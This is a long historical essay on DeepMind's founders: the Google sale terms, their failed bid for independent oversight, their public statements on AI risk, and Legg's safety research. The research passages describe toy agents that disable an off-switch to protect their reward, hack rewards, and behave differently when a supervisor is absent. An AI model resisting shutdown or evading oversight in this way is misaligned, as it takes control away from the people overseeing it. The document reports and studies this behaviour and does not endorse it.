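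Hassabis told Perrigo in 2025 that his two main worries were that "bad actors" would use AI for harm and, separately, that people would fail to keep control of increasingly autonomous systems. He thought the size of the second risk was unknown but still significant. Some of his staff draw the same distinction. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) noted that many other AI researchers had instead quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity.

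Based on the sale alone, fear of misuse explains the terms better than fear of extinction does, because it accounts for the military term and the board's stated purpose, both of which are well documented. Fear of extinction becomes more plausible in light of Legg's 2011 answers, since he was one of the sellers and had called AI his top risk for the century less than three years earlier. This reasoning doesn't extend to Hassabis or Suleyman, who could have wanted every one of these terms without sharing Legg's estimate.

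The terms are better evidence that the founders expected to succeed in building AGI. In 2013, most AI researchers thought AGI was too remote to discuss. A seller who agreed with them would have had little reason to pay barristers to settle who would own it.

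## The founders' attempts to secure independent oversight, 2015 to 2021

After the sale, DeepMind's founders had a promised board and a contract they might not have been able to enforce. In 2015 they began seeking stronger oversight, and they kept trying until 2021. People seldom spend six years on something they don't care about, especially when it frustrates their employer, so this effort is better evidence of conviction than a remark to a reporter. It is harder to tell whether the conviction was about safety, the power of large companies, or who should run DeepMind.

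### The safety board meets at SpaceX

The ethics and safety board first met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX. Musk and Page both attended, and the board reached no conclusions. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* history of the rivalry over AI, describes the meeting based on accounts from three people familiar with it.

A few months after the board's first meeting, Hassabis said its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. The board's deeper problem was that Musk and Page disagreed about whether it would be bad for machines to supplant humans, so they were unlikely to agree on what a safety board should prevent. According to Metz and colleagues, the two had quarrelled about AI's threat to humanity at Musk's birthday party a month or so before the meeting, and Page had called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. Isaacson dates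 the quarrel to 2013, and they may have had it more than once.

Musk also had a conflict of interest, because he was already planning a competitor. Emails from his later lawsuit show Sam Altman proposing a new laboratory and discussing how to recruit for it. Musk answered "Agree on all" on 24 June 2015, seven weeks before the SpaceX meeting. Disappointment with the board therefore can't have given him the idea, although it may have made him more determined. Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI to a later dinner, which Musk had with Altman and several researchers a few weeks after the party. They say that he was angry at losing DeepMind to Google and convinced that Page was wrong.

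OpenAI started at the end of 2015 as a non-profit, and its founding team included people who had worked at DeepMind. Some of those who left DeepMind for OpenAI thought a non-profit was a safer place to develop AI than a company that had to make money for Alphabet. Musk, who saw the danger in a single AGI project without serious rivals, told OpenAI's leaders in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it wanted "one mind to rule the world". By Mallaby's account, Hassabis did hope for such a project, because he saw it as a way to avoid a race.

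OpenAI's founders also had to decide who should control the technology. Emails that OpenAI later published show Altman proposing a non-profit in November 2015, with himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever as directors. Musk thought an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably work better. The group chose the non-profit and later found that it couldn't raise enough money that way. DeepMind, by contrast, had a rich parent company but very little protection from it.

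### Project Mario and the nine-member board

Google reorganised in 2015 under a new holding company, Alphabet, which could own other businesses separately from Google. Google's self-driving car project later became one of these businesses, Waymo. Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind. According to three people familiar with his efforts, Alphabet executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, told him that AI was too strategic to spin off. The executives also pointed out that Waymo could expect many customers, whereas DeepMind had only Google.

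The talks continued under the code name Project Mario, and Mallaby's biography of Hassabis contains most of what is publicly known about them. The founders sought a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, neither company could win a disputed vote without at least two of the independents.

Suppose each independent sides with DeepMind with probability *p*, and that they make up their minds separately. DeepMind then wins a disputed vote with probability:

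3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

| Chance that each independent sides with DeepMind | Chance that DeepMind wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | about 78% |

The independents would decide every dispute between the two companies, so it mattered a great deal how they were chosen. If Alphabet could reject candidates until it found three who usually agreed with it, DeepMind would lose about as often as it did as a subsidiary. If the three were friends of Hassabis, DeepMind would effectively be in control, and the oversight would not be independent.

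A majority vote also matters only if the losing side has to accept the result. If Alphabet could cut DeepMind's budget because the board had voted to delay a profitable system for a year of testing, DeepMind's managers would have a strong reason never to bring such a question to the board.

By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a short document outlining a deal's main points before lawyers write the contract. Term sheets are usually not binding on those points, so either side could still back out. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive when Page moved to run Alphabet, resisted the plan. Page, who had bought DeepMind, was free to think about the distant future, but Pichai ran the business that needed its research.

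### The plan to raise $5 billion and leave

The founders also prepared to leave Google. In Mallaby's account, they planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion of it.

The $5 billion would probably not have lasted until human-level AI, which Legg expected around 2028, more than ten years after the founders made the plan. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, or about $660 million. At that rate the money would have lasted roughly seven and a half years, or about four and a half if the annual loss had grown from that level by 30% a year. Both estimates are generous, because DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Google and could have stopped when the founders left.

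Ownership was a bigger obstacle. Google owned the company and held its employees' contracts, so the founders could resign but could not take DeepMind with them. They would have had to start again without its software, its patents or Google's computers, and persuade researchers to give up secure, well-paid jobs to join them.

The founders' one real threat was that researchers would leave with them. If Google believed that half of DeepMind's researchers would follow Hassabis, it might prefer giving the laboratory some independence to losing them. The plan may therefore have been a bargaining tactic. Hoffman's pledge took the founders little effort to obtain and would have strengthened their position even if they never meant to use it.

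None of the founders resigned to start the new company, though resigning would have been much stronger evidence of conviction. They did take a risk by seeking $5 billion for it, since few employers would keep trusting executives who were raising money to compete with them. They were therefore willing to risk a serious quarrel with Google for independence, but apparently not to give up the laboratory they had built.

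### The "global interest company"

In June 2017 the founders presented staff with a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". Three people who knew about a staff retreat in Scotland that year said Hassabis and other leaders announced there that they intended to break away from Google. The two accounts probably describe the same event.

The founders took a risk by telling employees about their plan for an independent DeepMind. They could no longer drop the plan quietly, because people who had joined or stayed expecting independence would know if it failed. That they took this risk suggests they believed in the plan.

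The plan's aim is clearer than its legal details. In May 2021 Parmy Olson of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the founders had suggested a non-profit legal structure. The Verge (2021), in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, summarised her sources as saying the founders thought such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". In Britain, charities and other non-profits often use a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can gain control of it by buying shares.

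That would protect DeepMind from a takeover but leave Google with little to show for its investment. An owner can fund years of losses because it will keep the eventual profits. If DeepMind had no shareholders, Google would need some other return, such as the right to use DeepMind's inventions. The broader that right was, the less it would matter who formally controlled the company. A DeepMind board that could refuse to build a dangerous system, but had to license everything it did build to Google, would have no say over how Google used those systems.

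The terms under discussion in 2018 included $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year. That annual sum was more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss and three times the total the founders had hoped to raise elsewhere. Alphabet would presumably have supplied the money, so the founders would have escaped its control while still relying on it for nearly all their income. Their independence would have depended on how securely the contract bound Alphabet to keep paying.

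The parties never completed the deal. Suleyman, the founder most worried about corporate power, left DeepMind in 2019. There is no good evidence that his departure ended the talks, which continued for more than a year without him.

### How the talks ended in 2021

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. Olson reported that Google had said non-profit status made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind.

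Google also settled the question of oversight in its own favour, placing DeepMind's work under a board that Olson described as "staffed mostly by senior Google executives". The Verge identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Senior executives answer for Google's profits, and the founders had spent six years trying to keep people in that position from having the final say. However, executives may know a product's risks better than outsiders do, and they have the authority to stop it.

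Nobody announced what happened to the older ethics and safety board, or to the contract that reportedly gave it control of any AGI. The founders may have given up those rights during the talks, or the rights may still formally exist. Outsiders therefore don't know who is supposed to control an AGI if DeepMind builds one.

A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had "operational autonomy". This leaves little doubt that the talks took place, but the statement did not mention a plan to leave Alphabet, and Google has not confirmed the $5 billion plan or Hoffman's pledge. In 2025, ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told reporters that he and his co-founders had tried to isolate DeepMind from corporate interference. Their accounts support the outline of Mallaby's story but not its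 figures.

### Why Google had no reason to agree

The founders had the most bargaining power before they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered more money than Google but refused the founders' conditions on military use and oversight, and lost the deal. With two rich buyers competing, the founders could reject one and still sell to the other. After the sale, Google was the only owner and could keep refusing their requests for independent oversight.

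DeepMind's success then made independence harder to secure. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, while the founders were negotiating, and the win showed how much DeepMind might be worth. That could help the founders attract investors, but it also gave Google a strong reason to keep the company. Google would have released a failing laboratory more easily, but the founders couldn't have raised $5 billion for one.

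AI also became central to Google's products. In 2017 researchers at Google Brain published the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. OpenAI used it to build increasingly capable systems, including GPT-3, released in 2020. By then, letting DeepMind go would have meant giving up one of Google's two main AI research groups just as a competitor was catching up.

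OpenAI's history suggests that DeepMind's founders would have struggled even if Google had agreed. They were asking for something like OpenAI's original non-profit structure at a time when OpenAI was finding that it couldn't pay for frontier research that way. Musk tried to take control of OpenAI in late 2017 and left when the others resisted, and OpenAI suddenly needed money. It set up a for-profit company under the non-profit and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

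### Did the founders want safety, or just control?

A less flattering explanation is that the founders disliked having a boss, wanted to choose their own projects and keep more of the rewards, and could cite safety as a respectable reason to ask for more independence. Many founders who sell a company soon want it back, mostly for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

Greed is the weakest part of this explanation. The founders turned down a larger payout from Facebook, if Metz and colleagues are right, and later proposed a structure that might have left them with no shares to sell. Hassabis also neglected an obvious way to make money. From late 2015 DeepMind and the asset manager BlackRock discussed DeepTick, a project to apply AI to financial trading. DeepMind later pursued the idea alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers, but according to people who knew about the project, Hassabis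 was focused on other things and it fizzled out.

The trading project also counts slightly against the flattering explanation. If it had worked, it could have given DeepMind the income of its own that it lacked when it tried to leave. A founder determined to become independent above all else might have made the project a priority. But the technology may not have been good enough, since it beat the market only some of the time in simulations.

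A desire for autonomy is much harder to rule out as a motive. DeepMind was a wholly owned subsidiary, so even three of the nine votes on the proposed board, with a chance to persuade the independent members, would have been a large gain. Someone who cared only about autonomy would gladly have accepted the offer.

The two motives, safety and autonomy, are easier to tell apart in a case where they conflicted. Around 2019, according to four people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive suggested to Hassabis over dinner in Silicon Valley that if either laboratory got close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two teams should then work together. The proposal was meant to stop either laboratory from cutting corners on safety, but Hassabis preferred to go on alone.

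Hassabis planned to build a lead and use the time to make AI safe, but the plan could fail if even one rival stayed close. The proposal to join forces with OpenAI addressed that weakness. OpenAI would no longer be a threat, and the two laboratories could take as long as their lead over the next competitor allowed. Hassabis would have had to share control of the final stage, and he declined.

He may have had good reasons. Each side would have had to judge for itself when it was "close", and could have kept quiet to protect its lead. Google might not have let him promise its most valuable technology to a company that was about to become, or had just become, Microsoft's partner. He may also have doubted that OpenAI was careful enough to be a safe partner. Still, someone who put safety first might have been expected to make a counter-offer, and there is no report that he did.

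People who know Hassabis say he believes he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. If so, this would explain why he sought both safety and control, since he would have seen being in charge of AGI as the surest way to make it safe. Millicosm notes that he identifies strongly with the hero of *Ender's Game* and wants a pivotal role in an encounter between two groups of intelligences. His belief that he is the best person to develop AI could be sincere. Musk and Altman seem to have believed the same about themselves, though at most one of the three can be right.

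The founders asked for a board of nine that included three outsiders, who could in principle side with Alphabet and outvote them. If the outsiders were to be independent in practice, this was a real concession. It would suggest that the founders did not trust only themselves, since they could have tried to fill those seats with allies or avoid having them at all. Whether the outsiders would have been independent depends on details of the appointments that are not public.

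Hassabis gained power inside Google after the talks failed. In 2023, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. This gave him more researchers and computing power than an independent DeepMind could have afforded, but less separation from Google's business. Victor's 2024 profile, *Google's Demis Hassabis Chafes Under New AI Push*, nevertheless described control as what he most wanted and didn't have.

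The founders probably cared about both autonomy and how AGI would be governed, and had little interest in getting richer. They reportedly argued for a non-profit on the grounds that no single company should control such powerful AI. That is a concern about the concentration of power, and it would apply just as well to an AGI that obeyed its owner perfectly. Fear of extinction may also have been part of their thinking, especially Legg's, but accounts of the talks cover Hassabis much more than Legg. The six years of effort are therefore good evidence that the founders expected AGI to be extremely powerful, but only slight evidence that they expected it to kill people.

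### From company boards to a government regulator

Hassabis's later proposals suggest that he stopped relying on a board inside the company. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes his 2026 call for a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government. It would govern every company that produces a frontier model. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

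A regulator would fix a weakness that Project Mario could not have fixed. A board at DeepMind could have delayed only DeepMind's systems. If it had imposed a year of testing, OpenAI and Anthropic could have used the year to overtake DeepMind, and DeepMind's directors would have known that when they voted. A regulator can impose the same delay on all American laboratories at once, so none of them would fall behind another by complying. Laboratories in other countries could still benefit from the delay.

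Events at OpenAI in November 2023 gave reason to doubt that a board could control an AI company. The directors tried to remove Altman because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors pressured them, employees threatened to follow him out, and the board backed down within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, which is more than DeepMind's founders ever secured over Google, but they lost because the company couldn't function without its staff and funding. An independent DeepMind that depended on Alphabet for $1.5 billion a year would have faced the same kind of pressure.

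A government regulator wouldn't provide everything the founders had asked for. They had wanted to keep DeepMind's technology away from armed forces, and a standards body inside the US government might test carefully for loss of control without limiting that government's own military use of the technology. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* called Google's Pentagon contract "a cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold the company on the condition that nothing like it would happen.

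### What the 2026 change did to DeepMind's independence

DeepMind had little independence left by August 2026. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive that month and became chair, he and Pichai told staff that Koray Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers, while Hassabis would advise. Hassabis described the laboratory as "the AI engine room of Google".

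The announcement made Hassabis chair but gave him no power to overrule or replace Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. The chair of an independent company, by contrast, leads a board that can usually dismiss the chief executive. If Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu disagreed about whether a model was safe to release, Hassabis could still argue his case to Pichai, but he would no longer be running the laboratory.

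Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that without a chief executive of its own, the laboratory was being partly absorbed into Google. One of them called it a "small step" in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. Both accounts can be accurate, because a laboratory can choose its research topics while someone else decides how to use the results.

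Hassabis seems to have stepped back from his CEO duties by choice. Two people familiar with his thinking said that the move had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had pushed him out (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). He had increasingly been handing the daily work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. If they are right, Hassabis, who had once planned to take DeepMind out of Google, chose to give up operational control of it when, as he told his staff, he felt AGI was "close at hand". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted control above all else, unless he had concluded that the job no longer gave him much control.

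In May 2026, a group of DeepMind's London staff began campaigning for a union in response to the Pentagon contract and Google's 2025 decision to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. Like the founders in 2017, the staff have leverage because Google can't stop the laboratory's researchers from leaving. Several prominent researchers had already gone to Anthropic, including Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate, John Jumper.

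## Public statements and safety research, 2014 to early 2023

DeepMind's founders said very little in public about human extinction while they were privately pressing Google for independent oversight. When they mentioned the dangers of advanced AI, they usually described them as distant or manageable. But during the same years, Legg's research team studied how a machine might resist shutdown or misbehave when nobody was watching.

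### The joint essay and the open letter of 2015

In 2015 all three founders signed a short essay for Edge, *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They wrote that everyone should be thinking "very seriously" about the safety and ethics of AI, but denied that human-level AI might be just around the corner. They blamed Hollywood for the doomsday images in the press, and wrote that "the reality is not so extreme". They expected the remaining technical problems to take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to work on safety.

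Legg's name on this essay is a little surprising, since four years earlier he had called AI his number one risk for the century. Someone can consistently think disaster quite possible and find the films silly, but few readers of Edge would have guessed that Legg had said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" about extinction within a year of human-level AI.

The essay's timing also fits poorly with Legg's earlier forecasts. If a generation means 25 years, the essay puts human-level AI at around 2040. Legg's December 2011 curve gave less than a 5% chance that it would take that long, and his answers to Kruel imply about 20%. He may have read "a generation of researchers" as a group of people rather than a length of time. Or he may have accepted his co-founders' wording because all three had to sign the essay.

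The founders also signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn helped found. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the letter was dated 11 January and had just over 70 signers at that point. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman were the sixth, seventh and eighth names on the list, which eventually grew to thousands.

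The founders were early, but signing the letter committed them to little. It recommended research on making AI do "what we want", and its only reference to danger was the phrase "potential pitfalls". Yudkowsky signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who has long dismissed fears of extinction. Because both men signed, the founders' signatures don't show where their own views fell between the two.

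### Suleyman's "distraction"

Suleyman was much blunter at a machine-learning event in London on 5 June 2015. Mizroch (2015), in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, quoted him as saying that existential risk had "become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He described AI as a tool, like a washing machine or a tractor, that people direct and whose capabilities they limit. Business Insider's *Google* reported that he also spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought more urgent.

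Mizroch's opening sentence makes Suleyman sound harsher than he was. It describes Google's researchers as calling anyone who warns of destruction by AI "preposterous", but in the quotation further down, Suleyman applied that word to spending time on consciousness and robot rights. He said existential risk got too much attention, which is a claim about priorities. But the comparison with washing machines goes further because it assumes that people will stay in control, which Legg had doubted.

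Suleyman spoke of "our perspective", so he may have been giving the company's line. But in September 2023, years after he left DeepMind, he again dismissed the existential threat, calling it a "completely bonkers distraction" and saying there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss (Confino, 2023, *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*). By then he ran another AI company and had his own commercial reasons to sound calm, but he probably meant it both times.

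Suleyman took AI's nearer-term problems seriously. According to The Guardian, DeepMind was one of five founding members of the Partnership on AI, an industry body on ethics, and he was the body's interim co-chair. He told Mizroch that he had objected to Page about the secrecy of the ethics and safety board. He also admitted that Google had only three or four people working on AI ethics so far, at a time when DeepMind employed around 140 researchers.

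Hassabis was more guarded. His press remarks in 2015 and 2016 were mostly about procedure. He wanted a calm debate before naming the board's members, and he promised to keep DeepMind's work away from armies, which is a concern about misuse. Neither remark shows whether he thought a machine might kill everyone.

### The Asilomar conference

All three founders attended the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) reproduces the programme, which matches their interests fairly closely. Suleyman sat on a panel about automation and work. Hassabis gave a talk in the session on how people might create human-level AI. Legg spoke before Bostrom and Tallinn in a session called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?"

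The organisers posted recordings only with each speaker's approval. The page has Bostrom's and Tallinn's talks but not Legg's. He may have refused permission, or the recording may have failed. He didn't avoid the subject altogether, since the page has a video of a panel on technical safety research that included him.

Hassabis joined a panel on what would happen if people succeeded in building AGI. The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* contains a partial transcript. He said he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety work because it didn't improve capability. He suggested that the leading developers might agree on safety procedures, or even to spend three years verifying their systems.

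This is the most revealing known public statement by any of the founders between the sale and 2022. Companies test ordinary products for weeks or months, but a three-year halt by every leading laboratory makes sense only if the technology being tested could do enormous damage and its makers can't tell by inspecting it whether it will. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the report that Hassabis later turned down OpenAI's suggestion that the two laboratories join forces when they were near AGI.

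### What the texts committed the founders to

The conference produced the Future of Life Institute's 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Under Principle 5, developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Under Principle 21, "catastrophic or existential risks" should be met with efforts to reduce them "commensurate with their expected impact".

Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, a 1% chance of it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Someone who judged risks by expected impact could therefore have reason to put a lot of work into the problem even if they considered extinction very unlikely, but not if they considered it impossible.

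The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons was the only one of the three texts that placed a prohibition on its signers. It didn't cover drones under human control or autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). Suleyman had already signed an appeal to the United Nations on the same subject in 2017, according to Fortune (2018).

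| Text | Founders' part | What a signer accepts | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | All three signed | Research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely | No mention |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | All three attended the conference; signatures unconfirmed | Developers should cooperate on safety and plan for risks in proportion to expected impact | Named in principle 21 |
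| Weapons pledge, July 2018 | All three signed, as did DeepMind | A promise not to take part in or support lethal autonomous weapons | No mention |

The only firm promise was about misuse, and it is uncertain whether the founders signed the only text that named existential risk.

### Legg's team and learning from human preferences

Legg rarely gave interviews. A January 2017 Business Insider profile, summarised in NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, noted that he gave far fewer talks and quotes than his co-founders. For his views on extinction, the profile drew on answers he had given LessWrong in 2011.

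His research is therefore the best guide to his views in these years. Besides hiring and helping to set the company's direction, he led its safety work. A later profile in Time described his team's task as ensuring that powerful systems do what their creators intend, and preventing a catastrophe caused by a system that develops harmful goals on its own. He had written about that danger, which does not involve bad actors, before DeepMind existed.

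The team's most influential paper was *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which Legg wrote with two DeepMind colleagues and three researchers from OpenAI, among them Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody normally has to write the rule that awards the points, and this is hard for goals that people recognise but can't define, such as a good backflip. The researchers had the program learn the rule from people instead:

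1. The program acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long.
2. The person picks the clip that is closer to what they want.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people pick.
4. The program practises to raise its score, which produces new clips for people to compare.

If R_A and R_B are the total scores that the reward model gives to two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer clip A with probability:

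e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

For example, if two clips have scores of 3 and 2, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is about 73%. If the person picks the second, training raises its score relative to the first.

The method needed little human effort. People judged less than 1% of the program's experience. Simulated robots learned to move nearly as well from 700 comparisons as they did from the true reward, and one learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

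The method could also fail when the researchers stopped updating the reward model during training. Some programs playing the table-tennis game *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. The model rewarded this, although nobody wanted it.

Other researchers later applied the method to language models, and it became a standard way to train chatbots, including ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites both the original work and the later work on language models.

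That success makes the paper weaker evidence of what Legg feared, because even a company that had never thought about extinction would want its products to do what customers ask. The method may even have sped up the race that Hassabis had warned about at Asilomar, by helping turn language models into something the public would use. Working with OpenAI is stronger evidence of Legg's concern, because it meant sharing a useful technique with DeepMind's closest rival.

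### Gridworlds and reward modelling

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small computer worlds, each a grid of squares, that test for eight safety problems. Legg was the last of the paper's eight authors, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. In each world the program receives a reward, and the researchers also keep a score, hidden from the program, for whether it behaved as they intended. In some worlds the two differ, so a program can do very well on one and badly on the other.

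One world is a boat race that rewards a program for crossing certain squares in the right direction, and the program can keep collecting rewards by circling in a small loop without finishing a lap. In another, the program is supposed to water tomatoes but can put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. A third has a shortcut that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present.

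The off-switch world deals with the problem behind what the 2017 profile called DeepMind's "big red button". The program has to cross a square where it may be stopped, and it can make a detour to disable the switch first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is worth 50 points, each step costs 1, the direct route takes 6 steps and the detour makes it 12. If there is a 50% chance of a stop, and a stopped program scores nothing, the expected rewards are:

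- leaving the switch alone: 0.5 × (50 − 6) = 22
- disabling it: 50 − 12 = 38

The program disables the switch because it can't collect points once it is stopped. It doesn't need to be given a survival goal to do this. The researchers tested A2C and Rainbow, two of the best learning programs of the time, and neither could solve the set of problems satisfactorily. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the worlds with programs built on language models.

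I think these toy worlds are better evidence of belief in the risk than the more famous paper. Nobody in 2017 was selling a product that could resist being switched off or misbehave once its supervisor left. The research would have been of little use to a company worried only about the next few years, but it is roughly where someone who expected human-level AI around 2028 and feared losing control of it would have started. The worlds were cheap to build, though, so they don't show how much of DeepMind's budget Legg could or wanted to spend on safety.

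*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), with Legg again as last author, set out a plan to extend learning from human feedback to tasks that people can't easily judge. If a program wrote a novel, for instance, a person might need days to read it and compare it with another. The researchers suggested first training simpler assistants to summarise the plot or check the prose, then having the person use their help to judge the novel. Programs trained this way could then help people judge still harder work.

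The plan assumes that judging work is easier than doing it and that the assistants are honest. If an early assistant learned to hide faults, the person relying on it would reward the next program for having them. Still, the plan was a concrete answer to the problem Legg had described to Kruel, that nobody could make AGI safe before knowing roughly how it would work. By 2018 Legg was willing to bet that AGI would learn from rewards, and the plan was meant to make that kind of system safe.

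These papers show that Legg kept treating loss of control as a real engineering problem for years after he stopped discussing it publicly, though none of them gives a probability of extinction.

### Hassabis's warning in *Time*

Hassabis changed his tone in an interview with Time, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (12 January 2023). "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said. He compared some people in his field to experimentalists who don't realise they are "holding dangerous material". According to Time's paraphrase, he thought AI was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage human civilisation.

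He didn't mention extinction, and the magazine's examples, such as new chemical weapons and hacking by rogue states, were about misuse. His image of the careless experimentalist instead describes someone who means no harm but causes an accident.

Perrigo later disclosed that Hassabis had given this warning in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing makes the warning more credible, because two months later a call for everyone to slow down would have sounded like a complaint from the company that had fallen behind.

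DeepMind's own conduct was less cautious. Earlier that year it had published the Chinchilla research, which showed that developers were training large models inefficiently and could get better ones from the same computing power. Hassabis said an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing would help less scrupulous companies. They went ahead partly because "we weren't the only people to know". But publishing spread the findings beyond the few rivals that already knew, presumably to the companies the board was worried about. Hassabis added that the industry might soon have to stop publishing so openly.

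He had also become less open about oversight. In 2016 he had told reporters that the ethics board from the Google sale was making good progress. Now he wouldn't confirm that it existed, saying it was "all confidential". DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, chaired a separate internal committee, which passed disagreements up to the company's leaders. When the magazine asked what would happen if those leaders disagreed with Alphabet, she answered, "We haven't had that issue yet." By then Alphabet had ended the talks on independence.

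### Why the public language was so mild

One explanation is that AGI seemed far off. The founders gave this reason in 2015, and it fits Hassabis fairly well, since he grew more alarmed as the technology improved and spoke up before the rest of the world was paying attention. It doesn't fit Suleyman, who was just as dismissive in 2023, or Legg. In 2015 Legg's central forecast put AGI only 13 years away, and he had argued since his thesis that people who waited until AGI looked close would run out of time.

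Another possible explanation is that the founders thought alarm would do harm. Legg had told Kruel in 2011 that a late panic might start an arms race, and the founders had since seen something similar happen. By the usual account, Hassabis warned Musk about AI in 2012, and three years later Musk was alarmed enough to help found a competitor. People with this worry would say little to newspapers and more to colleagues and specialists, as Legg did. He gave almost no interviews, but he published technical papers and spoke about superintelligence at Asilomar.

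An unworried founder would also have said little to newspapers, so this explanation needs support from what the founders did out of public view. The research provides that support for Legg. The support is weaker for Hassabis, because the private negotiations had so much to do with who would control DeepMind. Working for Google also gave all three a reason to be careful. When Mizroch asked about the secret ethics board, Suleyman agreed that it shouldn't be secret and then said, "Fundamentally we remain a corporation."

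Suleyman said that extinction was the wrong thing to worry about, and he spent his time on weapons, health data and industry ethics. Legg's silence is harder to interpret, but it ended when staying silent no longer protected much. The alarm was already public by May 2023, when he and Hassabis both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

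## The 2023 extinction statement and what its signers have said since

In May 2023, Hassabis and Legg signed the extinction statement, which warned that AI might end the human race. Their laboratory was under heavy pressure to build faster at the time. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google had a comparable product on sale. After DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April 2023, Hassabis also led the work on Gemini, Google's largest model yet.

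### The pause letter Hassabis refused to sign

That spring, Hassabis had declined to sign a more demanding text, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) noted that few people at the leading laboratories did.

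Hassabis later gave Mallaby, his biographer, three reasons for refusing to sign the call for a pause. Only the signers would have stopped, when "you need the whole world to pause, including China". Nobody could have monitored a pause. And a pause might have made things worse, because chips and data centres would have kept improving during it. He said that after a ten-year moratorium a gifted teenager in a garage might own a computer as powerful as a data centre, whereas in 2023 the race at least involved only a few leading companies whose heads knew each other.

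The first two reasons are good objections to the letter, but the third is an objection to something its organisers hadn't proposed. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% in six months and 32-fold in ten years. Even a 32-fold gain wouldn't be enough to fit a data centre's computing power in a garage. Matching 10,000 AI chips with one would take more than 13 doublings, or about 27 years. A long moratorium would also reduce demand for AI chips, and so probably slow their improvement.

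His refusal is compatible with his suggestion at Asilomar in 2017 that the leading developers might spend three years verifying their systems, if he wanted to save such a pause until AGI was close. Legg's view that safety researchers need a concrete design to work on would support that timing.

Someone could also refuse to sign and still take the risk seriously. Yudkowsky refused too, because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether and, if necessary, bomb data centres that defied the ban.

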